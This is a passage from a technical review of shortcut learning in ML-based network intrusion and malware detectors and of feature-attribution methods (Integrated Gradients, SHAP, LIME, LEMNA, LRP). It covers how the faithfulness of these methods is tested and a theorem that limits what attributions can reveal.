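Kitsune, the fourth detector, learns to reconstruct 115 statistics of normal traffic and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of an attack. Jacobs and colleagues tested it on a simulated infection of small household devices by Mirai, malware that takes over such devices to launch flooding attacks. A tree with three rules reproduced most of the variation in Kitsune's error (R² of 0.94) from packet counts over two time windows. The simulated attack sent about six times as many packets per second as the benign traffic. When Jacobs and colleagues spaced out some of the attack packets, the errors for the attack fell into the benign range. Volume is a sensible feature for detecting floods, unlike the order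 of bytes in a file, but the recording exaggerated the attack's volume. Spacing out the packets also raised the error for some benign packets, for reasons Jacobs and colleagues could not determine.

### One shortcut is enough

Jacobs and colleagues conclude that demonstrating one shortcut is enough to show that a detector cannot be trusted, but finding none does not show that it can. The VPN detector and nPrintML support the second point, because each could use other features in place of those in its tree. An expert who removed the first suspicious feature and found no loss of accuracy might have judged either model trustworthy.

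Whether a detector can reasonably rely on a feature depends on where it will be used. Wang and colleagues argue that features such as IP addresses may be useful in an industrial network whose layout never changes. They also consider a website's name a valid signal for identifying an app but a fragile one for detecting malware, because malware writers can change the name. Finding that a detector relies on a shortcut refutes a claim that it performs well in general, but the shortcut may be harmless in one fixed setting.

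These cases do not show how common the problem is, since Jacobs and colleagues could examine only models with public code and data. In the January 2025 editorial *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues extended the count to nine models from eight papers. They judged none of the models credible and traced every fault to the training data, as with the malware collections. But their survey was informal, the editorial was not peer-reviewed, and six of its seven authors had built Trustee.

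### What is left to learn from encrypted traffic

Traffic classifiers also identify apps, websites and malware families from encrypted connections. According to *SoK: Decoding the Enigma of Encrypted Network Traffic Classifiers* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a classifier can learn nothing from text encrypted with TLS 1.3, the current version of the standard web encryption protocol, except its length. A classifier that reads bytes and scores highly is therefore probably using lengths, headers or unencrypted content.

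Wickramasinghe and colleagues found no encryption in 98.9% of the sessions in ISCXVPN2016, the dataset used for the VPN detector, and 94.7% of those in USTC-TFC2016, a standard malware dataset. They looked for particular protocols, such as TLS, so the 98.9% may include VPN traffic encrypted in other ways. Another common dataset, CSTNET-TLS1.3, contained only encrypted sessions.

Headers can reveal the label in several ways. For example, at the start of a TLS connection, the client usually sends the website's name in plain text. Researchers often use this name to label the data, so a model that reads it can get the label directly from it. The name is normally within the first 800 bytes or so of a session, and many classifiers read 784 bytes or more.

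TCP sequence numbers can identify a session. They start at a random 32-bit value and rise as data flows, so their leading bits hardly change. A one-megabyte transfer changes about the lowest 20 bits, leaving 12 that stay almost constant and can take 4,096 values. If a researcher splits packets randomly between the training and test data, packets from one session will end up in both. A model can then memorise which label goes with which leading bits and use them to label the test packets.

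Wang and colleagues searched 19 datasets for such features with BiasSeeker. This method ranks packet fields, correcting for the information expected by chance, and an expert then reviews the highest-ranked fields. Addresses and ports ranked near the top in all three tasks, which were VPN, malware and app classification. The TCP window size limits how much data a sender may have in transit. For the same apps, its distribution differed greatly between a fast, stable connection and a slow one that lost packets, while packet lengths barely changed.

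To test for reliance, Wang and colleagues also blanked or randomised the fields in six datasets, using a decision tree and NetMamba, a neural network that is first trained on large amounts of unlabelled traffic (pretraining) and then adapted to a task. Removing addresses and ports lowered the accuracy of both models on all six datasets. Randomising them lowered NetMamba's accuracy by about 10 percentage points on ISCXVPN2016, from 88.5% to 78.2%, but by less than one point on USTC-TFC2016.

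The results for website names were less clear. Wang and colleagues write that removing them consistently lowered accuracy, but their own figures include several increases. On SurfsharkVPN, NetMamba's accuracy rose from 96.2% to 97.8% when they blanked the names, though each run tested only about 150 flows from this dataset, so the difference is two or three flows. Blanking the sequence and acknowledgment numbers in the same dataset lowered NetMamba's accuracy by more than 10 points but the decision tree's by only about 1.4, so two accurate models can depend on different fields of the same data.

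### Do newer traffic models have the same faults?

*Shortcut in Generalization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested three pretrained models, NetMamba, ET-BERT and YaTC, on ISCXVPN2016, USTC-TFC2016 and CSTNET-TLS1.3. Raising the share of sending addresses that appeared in both the training and test data from none to all increased ET-BERT's accuracy by 32 points and a simple linear model's by 33. With addresses, ports and frame numbers masked throughout, the gain was only about 8 points.

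They also found similar redundancy in the VPN detector. On ISCXVPN2016, a classifier that used only the destination port scored 48 points lower when they kept each flow's packets together instead of splitting them at random. Yet removing the port from a classifier that used all the fields lowered its score by only 0.1 points, because the other fields made up for it.

In another experiment, Yu and colleagues compared two ways of removing IP addresses. In the first, they set the addresses to zero only in the test data. In the second, they set them to zero in both the training and test data and retrained the model. The figures are F1 scores in percent, averaged over classes.

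| Model and dataset | Original addresses | Zeroed in test data only | Zeroed in both, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT, CSTNET-TLS1.3 | 82.4 | 4.3 | 35.3 |
| YaTC, USTC-TFC2016 | 99.4 | 88.4 | 99.5 |
| NetMamba, USTC-TFC2016 | 99.4 | 86.4 | 99.4 |

Yu and colleagues warn against using the loss in the third column to measure how much information addresses contribute, because zeroing the addresses also makes the test data differ from the training data. Retraining removed the loss for YaTC and NetMamba but not for ET-BERT, whose remaining loss may reflect lost information, a poor fit with its pretraining, or both.

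The two tests concern different models. The original YaTC relied on addresses, since changing them changed its outputs. The retrained YaTC is a new model that reached the same score without them. An auditor checking how a deployed detector behaves needs the test without retraining, while a developer deciding whether to drop a field needs the one with retraining. Neither test rules out shortcuts in the remaining input.

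According to Wang and colleagues, the published versions of all three models already leave out IP addresses. The table therefore shows what the models do when they receive addresses, but it may not explain how their developers obtained the original scores.

A stricter test keeps all flows started by the same machine on one side of the train-test split. On ISCXVPN2016, this lowered YaTC's F1 from 78.3% to 23.2% and NetMamba's from 72.6% to 23.6%. On USTC-TFC2016, both fell from about 99% to 75%, and the linear model did nearly as well at 74%. So the pretrained models had gained little that carried over to new machines. The test doesn't identify which features were responsible, and part of the fall may be because the data had too few machines to learn from.

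Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, also found that pretrained traffic models perform poorly without shortcuts, except for their own Pcap-Encoder, which learns from protocol headers. They doubt, however, that such a complex model would be practical. Other researchers now remove known leaks before comparing models. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) removes the website name for every method it tests on strongly encrypted traffic. It attributes most of the useful information in this traffic to the sequence of packets rather than their bytes. Sequences are harder to fake than a name, but a model can still learn a timing pattern that belongs to one experiment, as happened with the Heartbleed recordings.

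## What do attribution methods compute, and do they agree?

Trustee's trees describe how a detector treats a whole dataset. An analyst with a single alert needs an explanation of one output, and most tools for this are attribution methods. An attribution method takes an input x with M entries and the detector's output f(x), and gives each entry x_i a score r_i.

Two small detectors make the methods easier to compare. Both look at two properties of a file, and x1 and x2 are 1 if the file has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Detector A flags a file only if both properties are present, and detector B flags it if either is. Some methods also need outputs for values between 0 and 1, so suppose that two small neural networks compute the rules as follows:

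A(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

B(x1, x2) = min(1, x1 + x2)

Each detector outputs 1 to flag a file and 0 to clear it. The file has both properties, so both detectors flag it. If one property is removed, A clears the file but B still flags it.

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, r_i = ∂f/∂x_i, which measures how fast the output changes when x_i changes slightly. At (1, 1), A's gradient is 1 for each property. B's is 0 for each, because its output is already at its maximum. These scores match the effect of removing one property, but B's zeros also suggest that neither property matters, even though removing both would clear the file.

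A gradient measures how the output responds to tiny changes in an input, so it can miss the effect of larger changes. *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection* (Subasi, Cree and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attack score that is the sum of two terms. The first is 0.9 if traffic density T exceeds 7 and zero otherwise, and the second is 0.1 × H, where H is the share of the last ten weeks that saw an attack. Crossing the threshold adds 0.9 to the score, while H can add at most 0.1. But the gradient for T is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so a ranking by gradients puts H first.

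Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed Integrated Gradients (IG), which adds up the gradients along a straight line to x from a baseline x', the reference input:

r_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫ ∂f(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1

The integral is the average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the change in x_i from the start of the line to the end. With the baseline (0, 0), both properties equal α at every point on the line. A's output stays at 0 until α = 1/2 and then rises, while B's rises until α = 1/2 and then stays flat. The gradient is therefore 1 on half of the line and 0 on the other half, so each property gets an attribution of 1/2 in both detectors.

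IG scores add up to f(x) − f(x'), a property called completeness. Programs approximate the integral by computing the gradient at a limited number of points. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 points are enough to come within 5% of the integral.

Sundararajan and colleagues designed IG to satisfy two requirements. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. Plain gradients fail this requirement whenever an output has levelled off, as B's has. Implementation invariance requires that two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs get equal scores. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original claim that IG is the only suitable method of its kind. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and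 Razaviyayn, 2023) presents sets of axioms that only IG satisfies within a class of methods.

### Shapley values, LIME and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players and the detector's output is the payout. Let v(S) be the output when the features in the set S keep their actual values and all others take the baseline's values. The score of feature i is

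r_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. To see what this means, start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time. The Shapley value is the change in output when feature i switches, averaged over all possible orders.

Two properties can switch in two orders. Under A, switching property 1 changes the output by 0 if it switches first and by 1 if it switches second. Under B, the two values are reversed. The average change over the two orders is therefore 1/2 for both detectors, and the same holds for property 2.

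The number of sets doubles with each added feature. With 135 features there are about 4 × 10^40 sets, so a program has to sample them or use special structure in the model.

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a surrogate model to the neighbourhood of one input. It makes variants z_1, z_2 and so on by setting randomly chosen entries of x to 0, and runs the detector on each. It then finds the linear model g that minimises

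Σ_k π(z_k) × (f(z_k) − g(z_k))²

The weight π(z_k) is larger for variants closer to x. The coefficients of g are the scores. Some versions, such as the one in *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025), also penalise the complexity of g.

The file with both properties has only four possible variants. If all four get equal weight, g has a coefficient of 1/2 for each property under both detectors, and only its constant term differs, at −1/4 for A and 1/4 for B. If the variant (0, 0) gets no weight, g fits the other three exactly, and both coefficients are 1 for A and 0 for B. Whether LIME's coefficients distinguish the detectors therefore depends on the weighting the user chooses.

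Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which brings LIME and several other methods into one framework. Its general-purpose version, kernel SHAP, runs a regression like LIME's with the weight

π(z) = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where k is the number of features that keep their values in z, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose them. The weight is infinite for k = 0 and k = M, so g must match the detector exactly at the baseline and at x. With this weighting, the regression over all variants yields the Shapley values.

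### LEMNA and layer-wise relevance propagation

LEMNA is a method designed for security models. It replaces LIME's single linear model with a mixture of K linear models:

f(x) ≈ Σ_j π_j × (β_j · x + ε_j)

Here π_j is the weight of the j-th linear model, β_j holds its coefficients, which supply the scores, and ε_j is random noise. A mixture can follow a curved boundary between "malicious" and "benign" better than one linear model can. Because neighbouring bytes or instructions often work together, LEMNA also uses a fused lasso penalty, which pushes the coefficients of neighbouring features towards each other.

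LIME, kernel SHAP and LEMNA need only the detector's outputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), like the gradient methods, needs access to the network's weights. It starts with the output score and passes it back one layer at a time. In the common version called ε-LRP, unit i receives

R_i = Σ_j [a_i w_ij / (Σ_k a_k w_kj + ε)] × R_j

where a_i is the unit's activation, w_ij is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Each unit thus passes its score back in proportion to what the units below contributed. The aim is conservation, meaning that the scores in every layer have the same sum.

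A's network can be a single unit that adds x1, x2 and a constant of −1. At (1, 1) these contribute 1, 1 and −1, so LRP gives each property a score of about 1 and the constant about −1. B's network can compute 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2). Its max unit is inactive at (1, 1), so the constant 1 produces the whole output and both properties get 0. As *Explainable Deep Learning* (2020) points out, LRP does not address implementation invariance, so another network that computes the same rule may get different scores.

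| | Detector A (both needed) | Detector B (either is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| LIME with equal weights | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| ε-LRP | about 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Change in output if one property is absent | −1 | 0 |
| Change in output if both are absent | −1 | −1 |

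IG and Shapley values both have to divide a total of 1 between two interchangeable properties, so each property gets 1/2. A developer who reads these scores cannot tell whether dropping one property from the data would disable the detector or make no difference. The gradient and LRP do separate the two detectors, but a developer who trusts B's zeros might drop both properties. One number per feature cannot show that B still works if one property is removed but fails if both are. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges in its conclusion that IG does not address interactions between features or the logic of the network. Real detectors can behave like B. In the VPN detector, for example, many bytes could substitute for one another.

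### Where the baseline enters

In IG, the baseline is the start of the line. In Shapley values, it supplies the values of the features that have not yet switched. LIME in the form above implicitly uses a baseline of zeros, because it deletes a feature by setting it to 0. The plain gradient and ε-LRP have no explicit baseline.

A different baseline can change every score. If the baseline is (1, 0), a file with only the first property, IG scores the two properties 0 and 1 for A, because only the second property differs from the baseline. For B, both scores are 0, because B already flags the baseline. SHAP users often average over a set of background inputs instead of choosing one. If the four combinations of x1 and x2 are equally common in that set, each property's Shapley value is 3/8 under A and 1/8 under B. The scores differ because A flags a quarter of the background inputs and B flags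 three quarters, which leaves less of B's output to explain.

With an all-zero baseline, IG also gives a score of 0 to every input entry that is 0, because the factor x_i − x'_i is 0. If a neural network had learned to flag apps partly because they lacked the web address play.google.com, IG with that baseline would not show this.

Image researchers often use a black picture as the baseline, but *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* described choosing a baseline in general as an open question. For Drebin's features, a vector of zeros at least clearly represents an app with none of the listed strings. In raw bytes or packet headers, 0 is an ordinary value whose meaning depends on its position, so it doesn't stand for missing information.

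### Six methods on four security detectors

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues compared gradients, IG, LRP, LIME, SHAP and LEMNA on four neural networks they rebuilt from published work (*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, 2019). Drebin+ uses Drebin's features, and Mimicus+ detects malicious PDF documents from 135 named features. DAMD reads the raw instructions of Android apps, up to about 520,000 per app. VulDeePecker is the vulnerability detector that a simple linear model outperformed. The rebuilt networks' accuracy ranged from 90.8% for VulDeePecker to 99.4% for Mimicus+.

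Warnecke and colleagues measured how many of the ten highest-scoring features (50 for DAMD) each pair of methods shared, as a proportion. The lists differed considerably, and on VulDeePecker every method gave a different top ten. One VulDeePecker snippet contained a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory allocated for some data. IG highlighted the call that fills the source buffer with characters, while LIME highlighted the call that copies the data and scored the filling call as evidence against a vulnerability.

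To test which methods describe the detectors better, they deleted the features each method ranked highest for an input, one after another, and recorded the detector's score for its original verdict. They deleted a feature by setting it to zero or, for DAMD, by replacing it with an instruction that does nothing. If a method has found the features that matter, the score should fall quickly. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better. The last column gives the share of top features that stayed the same when they reran a method on the same input, averaged over the four detectors.

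| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Overlap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 1.000 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 1.000 |
| Gradients | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.353 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.289 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.279 |

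IG did best on three detectors and was almost level with LIME on the fourth. On DAMD, only deleting the features chosen by IG and LRP changed the output much. The table ranks the methods, but it has no row for features deleted in random order, so it doesn't show how much better than chance the weaker ones are.

LIME, SHAP and LEMNA gave different results from run to run because they rely on random variants of the input. For one PDF document, some of LEMNA's highest-scoring features in one run got very little weight in the next. On DAMD, the overlap between runs was at most 4% for all three methods. This is to be expected for LIME and LEMNA, which fit a regression with hundreds of thousands of coefficients to 500 variants per input. Such a regression has no unique solution without further constraints, and those constraints influence the result.

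An explanation must also be short enough to read. For one Android malware sample from DAMD's data, LRP scored 14 features above 0.2 after scaling, compared with 2,048 for LEMNA. In the excerpt that Warnecke and colleagues print, LEMNA marked every instruction. LEMNA's fused lasso probably contributes, since it spreads high scores to neighbouring instructions. LEMNA was also slow, taking about an hour for the largest app.

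Methods that use random variants give no useful answer for some inputs. SHAP returned only zeros for one benign app in Drebin+. Deleting features from a benign app rarely makes a detector call it malicious, so the regression has almost nothing to fit. Warnecke and colleagues found that at least about 5% of an input's variants had to change the detector's verdict for the result to be usable. About two thirds of the Drebin+ apps fell below that threshold.

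Warnecke and colleagues recommend IG and LRP for anyone who has the network's weights. An auditor without the weights could train a copy of the detector on its outputs and apply LRP to the copy. In their test, the copies' top ten features overlapped with the original's by about 70% on Drebin+ and 55% on Mimicus+. Most pairs of methods overlapped less on the same detector, but a typical list from a copy would still contain three or four wrong features. Warnecke and colleagues also warn that an attacker can deliberately make an explanation misrepresent the model's behaviour.

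They then used the explanations to look for features unrelated to security. Mimicus+ relied on counts of JavaScript, which is reasonable because JavaScript appears in 88% of the malicious documents and about 6% of the benign ones, but it also relied on the number of boxes in US letter size. Drebin+ treated a touchscreen, a launcher entry and internet permission together as a sign of a benign app, although all three are common in malware too. For malicious apps, its top features included the permission to send text messages, which fits malware that runs up charges. For VulDeePecker, the explanations gave high scores to semicolons, brackets and equality signs.

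Warnecke and colleagues report finding such artifacts in all four systems, but their discussion of DAMD describes none. The instructions that IG and LRP highlighted in DAMD belonged to malicious functions, such as code that intercepts text messages and phone calls. So the evidence for irrelevant features covers three of the four detectors, and it consists mainly of high scores that looked wrong to the researchers. Jacobs and colleagues also changed the suspicious features in the traffic and reran the detectors.

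### Conflicting explanations of intrusion detectors

SHAP and LIME are now standard in intrusion detection research, and *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) notes that applying SHAP is no longer a contribution in itself. Two studies from 2024 tested whether the results stay the same when the method or the training changes.

Subasi and colleagues trained linear models, decision trees and small neural networks on two datasets of network flows. One came from a 5G test network and had 1.2 million flows, 39% of them benign. The other, UDBLag, had 674,463 flows, of which only 4,016 were benign. They ranked features by SHAP, by the loss of accuracy after shuffling each feature, and by the models' own coefficients or importance scores.

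On the 5G data, the rankings were fairly consistent. All three methods gave the same top two features for the decision trees, and these features did not change with the random seed. One of them, a sequence number, also ranked first for the neural networks. On UDBLag, the top features changed with both the method and the seed.

They then retrained the neural network on UDBLag with a larger batch size (the number of examples per training step), a different split of the data or a different optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights). SHAP gave a new list of top features after each change. The list after all three changes together shared only one feature with the list after changing the optimizer alone. Accuracy varied by at most 0.1%, and a stricter score that accounts for unequal class sizes varied by at most 2%.

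Correlated features also made the results harder to interpret. In UDBLag, 30 of the 77 features had a correlation of at least 0.95 with some other feature. When Subasi and colleagues removed all 30 and retrained, the top features changed again. Some of this change was inevitable because several of the former top features had been removed.

They also trained a new decision tree on only the top three features from one model. The tree reached their threshold for good performance with one of five such sets on the 5G data and four of eleven on UDBLag. They conclude that lists of important features have no practical value for security experts.

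This claim goes further than the results support. When two methods disagree about one trained network, either at least one of them is a poor guide to what the network relies on, or they measure different things. But when one method gives different lists for two networks trained in different ways, both lists may be right, since equally accurate models can rely on different features. This is especially likely with UDBLag, where flagging every flow would be 99.4% accurate and many combinations of features may be able to pick out the few benign flows.

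In *Evaluating The Explainability of State-of-the-Art Machine Learning...*, Kumar and Thing (2024) compared SHAP with Trustee on three detectors for household and industrial devices. They took the features on one path through Trustee's tree and checked whether SHAP also ranked them highly for the inputs that follow that path. The two methods conflicted for Kitsune and ENIDrift and agreed for HorusEye.

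The agreement means little, because the tree for HorusEye had a fidelity (R²) of −1.365, so it predicted the detector's output worse than always guessing the average would have. The two lists for Kitsune shared only one feature, but they may conflict less than that suggests, because many features on both were packet counts grouped by different addresses or time windows, and such counts tend to rise and fall together. The lists for ENIDrift shared no features, and the features were numbered entries of a learned vector, with no meaning an analyst could check.

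Kumar and Thing could not complete all their planned comparisons. LIME needs a detector that outputs probabilities, and none of theirs did. The published code for LEMNA did not support their models. SHAP ran out of memory on a fourth detector, HELAD, when it tried to reserve 335 gigabytes.

Other studies found SHAP much more stable. *Extending XReason* (2025) ran SHAP and LIME twice on the same inputs from CIC-IDS-2017, the simulated traffic that contained the Heartbleed attacks. SHAP gave identical scores both times, but LIME's rankings changed every time. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites work in which SHAP scores for ensembles of decision trees stayed stable across different portions of the data. The most likely reason these results differ from Warnecke's is that SHAP is a family of algorithms. Versions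 for decision trees can compute Shapley values exactly, while kernel SHAP usually has to sample.

An attribution method can give the same answer twice and still be wrong. *Extending XReason* also compared SHAP's and LIME's feature rankings with those from a formal method, which produces provably correct explanations. The average rank correlation with the formal method was only 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME, where 1 means identical rankings. But SHAP divides credit for the output among the features, while the formal method proves which features guarantee that output, so a low correlation may partly reflect this difference in task.

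### How researchers test an explanation

Users often have to choose between conflicting explanations without knowing which is right. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of practitioners had encountered conflicting explanations of the same output. Researchers have proposed many tests of faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation reflects what the model does. One popular toolkit includes more than 35 measures.

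Deletion tests like Warnecke's are the most common. Insertion tests instead start from a blank input and restore the highest-scoring features first. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) adds a control that Warnecke's table lacks, which is deletion in random order. It tests 30 series of sales figures and repeats the test with five random seeds. Deleting features in order of their scores changed the forecast faster than deleting them in random order every time, so the attributions contained information about the model.

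Deletion also produces inputs unlike any in the training data, such as an app with half its instructions blanked out. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) explains that the output may then fall because the model has lost information it used, or because the altered input is strange. The test also needs a replacement value, which acts as another baseline. Warnecke and colleagues used zeros, while *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) uses random numbers. In one experiment that *Back to the Baseline* cites, the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the replacement value.

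Redundant features also make deletion scores hard to compare between detectors. If an experimenter deletes the two properties one at a time, in either order, the output of A, which needs both, goes from 1 to 0 to 0. The output of B, which needs only one, goes from 1 to 1 to 0. A smaller area under the deletion curve counts as a better score, so an explanation of A scores better than an equally good explanation of B. Deletion scores can rank methods on one detector, but a larger area for another detector doesn't show that its explanations are worse.

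Insertion and deletion scores are also easy to optimise. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises attributions directly for these scores and checks how much the results depend on the test's settings. Such attributions may be useful for finding influential features, but their deletion scores are no longer independent evidence that they are faithful.

Some researchers train a new model to avoid testing on inputs unlike the training data. In ROAR ("remove and retrain"), an experimenter deletes the highest-scoring features from all the data, trains a new model on the altered data and measures how much accuracy is lost. However, the scores were computed to explain the original model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists retraining among several kinds of faithfulness test that are not equivalent.

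When a permission x1 and a call x2 always occur together, a correct attribution for a model that computes x1 gives all the credit to x1. But if an experimenter deletes x1 and retrains, as in ROAR, the new model can use x2 and lose no accuracy, so the correct attribution looks wrong. The traffic model YaTC, which relied on IP addresses, behaved like this when Yu and colleagues removed them and retrained it. ROAR can show whether the data contain a substitute for a feature, but not whether the original model relied on that feature.

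Another test replaces the network's weights with random numbers, usually starting from the last layer and working backwards. If an explanation hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed the test in 2018 after noticing that some explanations of image classifiers looked convincing but had little to do with the classifier. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) explains that a program that traces the edges in a picture will highlight the outline of a dog whether or not a network uses that outline. According to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), the test showed that some methods for images depend on neither the model nor the data.

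Newer methods can fail this randomisation test too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and compared the explanations before and after. For SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, the similarity was about 0.99 on one measure and 1.00 on another. The paper also notes that other researchers have found important shortcomings in this kind of test, so a failure is a warning but doesn't prove that a method is useless.

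Passing the test shows even less, because an explanation can depend on the weights and still be wrong. If a perfect attribution method is altered to swap the scores of the first two features, its results respond to the weights exactly as much as before, so it does as well on the test as the original. The test can also miss the kind of error in the two-property example. Changing a network's weights to turn detector A into detector B changes what happens when one property is missing, but the IG scores for the file stay at 1/2 and 1/2.

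A more direct check uses a model whose rule the experimenter already knows. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) plants rules of the same types as A's and B's, some requiring two triggers together and others satisfied by any one of several, and checks whether the attributions recover the triggers. Models don't always follow the planted rule, so the benchmark scores attributions only where they do. Four of the larger models tested followed it in 88% to 97% of cases, while a smaller one failed on rules that needed two triggers. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses artificial data tables with known structure and finds that no single method is best under all conditions. Results on planted rules may not carry over to a detector with thousands of correlated features, but they can rule out a method that fails even when the answer is known.

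Which test to use depends on what the explanation is supposed to mean. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces the conflicts between tests to three choices: how to interpret an explanation as a claim about the model, which comparisons bear on that claim, and how to combine their results. In the two-property example, a score of 1/2 is correct if it means an equal share of the difference in output between the file and an empty one. It is wrong for both detectors if it means the effect of removing one property, which is 1 under A and 0 under B.

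## Can an attribution be proved to show what a model relies on?

Tests of faithfulness compare attribution methods on particular models. A proof could show more generally that users can always answer some question about a model from a method's scores, or that they can't. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a negative result for a group of methods that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The result concerns whether a user can tell from the scores what happens to a model's output when one feature increases or decreases from its current value.

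### Two models with the same score

A single feature, t, is enough to show the problem. Its baseline is 0 and its input value is 1. Model A outputs t. Model B outputs 2t until t reaches 0.75, where its output is 1.5, and 3 − 2t after that. At t = 1, Model B's output is back down to 1 and still falling.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the baseline, t = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at the input, t = 1 | 1 | 1 |
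| Shapley value and Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient at t = 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Output at t = 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

With a single feature, the Shapley value is the change in output from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient between the same two points. For B, the gradient is 2 over the first three quarters of the path and −2 over the last quarter, so the average is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

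Suppose t measures how fast a device sends packets, and the output is a detector's attack score. An analyst who takes the attribution of 1 to mean that faster traffic raises the score is right about A but wrong about B, whose score an attacker could lower by sending packets faster.

An attribution of 0 can also mislead. Let model C output 1 − t/4 up to t = 0.8, and t after that. Its output is 1 at both the baseline and the input, so its attribution is 0. But around t = 1 it behaves exactly like A.

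### What the theorem states

The theorem covers every attribution method that has two properties. Completeness again fixes the sum of the scores, now with the output averaged over all the examples in the baseline:

Σ_j r_j = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Linearity applies to models that are sums of separate functions, one for each feature. It requires each feature to get the same score it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth enough.

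Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user wants to decide between two claims, for example that raising the feature raises the output or that it lowers the output. The user sees only the attribution scores and applies a rule to them, which may involve chance. Specificity is the probability that the rule accepts the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it accepts the second claim when that is true. Both are worst-case probabilities over all the models for which the claim holds.

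A user who ignores the scores and picks the second claim with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, so the two always add up to 1. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any rule,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

No way of reading the scores is therefore guaranteed to beat guessing.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can take a continuous range of values around its current one, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models includes models that combine the behaviour in question inside that neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. The class of large enough neural networks built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, satisfies the second assumption.

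The proof constructs models like B. Suppose the user cares about values of t near the input, between 0.9 and 1.1. For any behaviour g(t) in that range and any score r, the proof builds a model f that equals g in the range and follows a straight line from g(1) − r at t = 0 to g(0.9) at t = 0.9. The model ignores all other features, so by linearity and completeness the score of t must equal f(1) − f(0), which is r.

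Because r can be anything, the same construction gives a rising model and a falling model with identical scores. A rule that uses only the scores must return "falling" with the same probability h for both, so its specificity is at most 1 − h and its sensitivity at most h. When the baseline is a set of examples instead of a single point, a suitable slope for the line produces the required average.

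### Cases the theorem leaves alone

In a linear model, the score of feature j is its weight times the difference between x_j and its baseline. Unless that difference is zero, the user can divide the score by it to recover the weight, which gives the effect of any change. The gradient, wherever it exists, gives the correct effect of an infinitesimal change. Integrated Gradients and SHAP can get this effect wrong because they also depend on the model's behaviour far from the input. In the example, only the gradient shows that B is falling.

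The proof also assumes continuous features. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few distinct values, such as packet lengths, but this would not cover Drebin's entries, which are either 0 or 1. Scores for such entries can still be ambiguous when features interact, as they were for the two-property detectors.

A more general objection is that a worst-case guarantee is too demanding, since models like B may be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues reply with a calculation over a simple family of models, of which ax² − x is one case. If a follows a standard normal distribution, the input is 1, and the baseline values have an average of 0 and an average square of 0.75, then the attribution is a/4 − 1 and the slope at the input is 2a − 1. When a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time, the attribution is negative although raising the feature raises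 the output. They put the error rate for the whole family between a quarter and a half. But their calculation assumes that the baseline's average is 0, a condition missing from the formal statement. With a single baseline of 0.9, the same calculation gives an error rate of only about 1%.

### Experiments on trained networks

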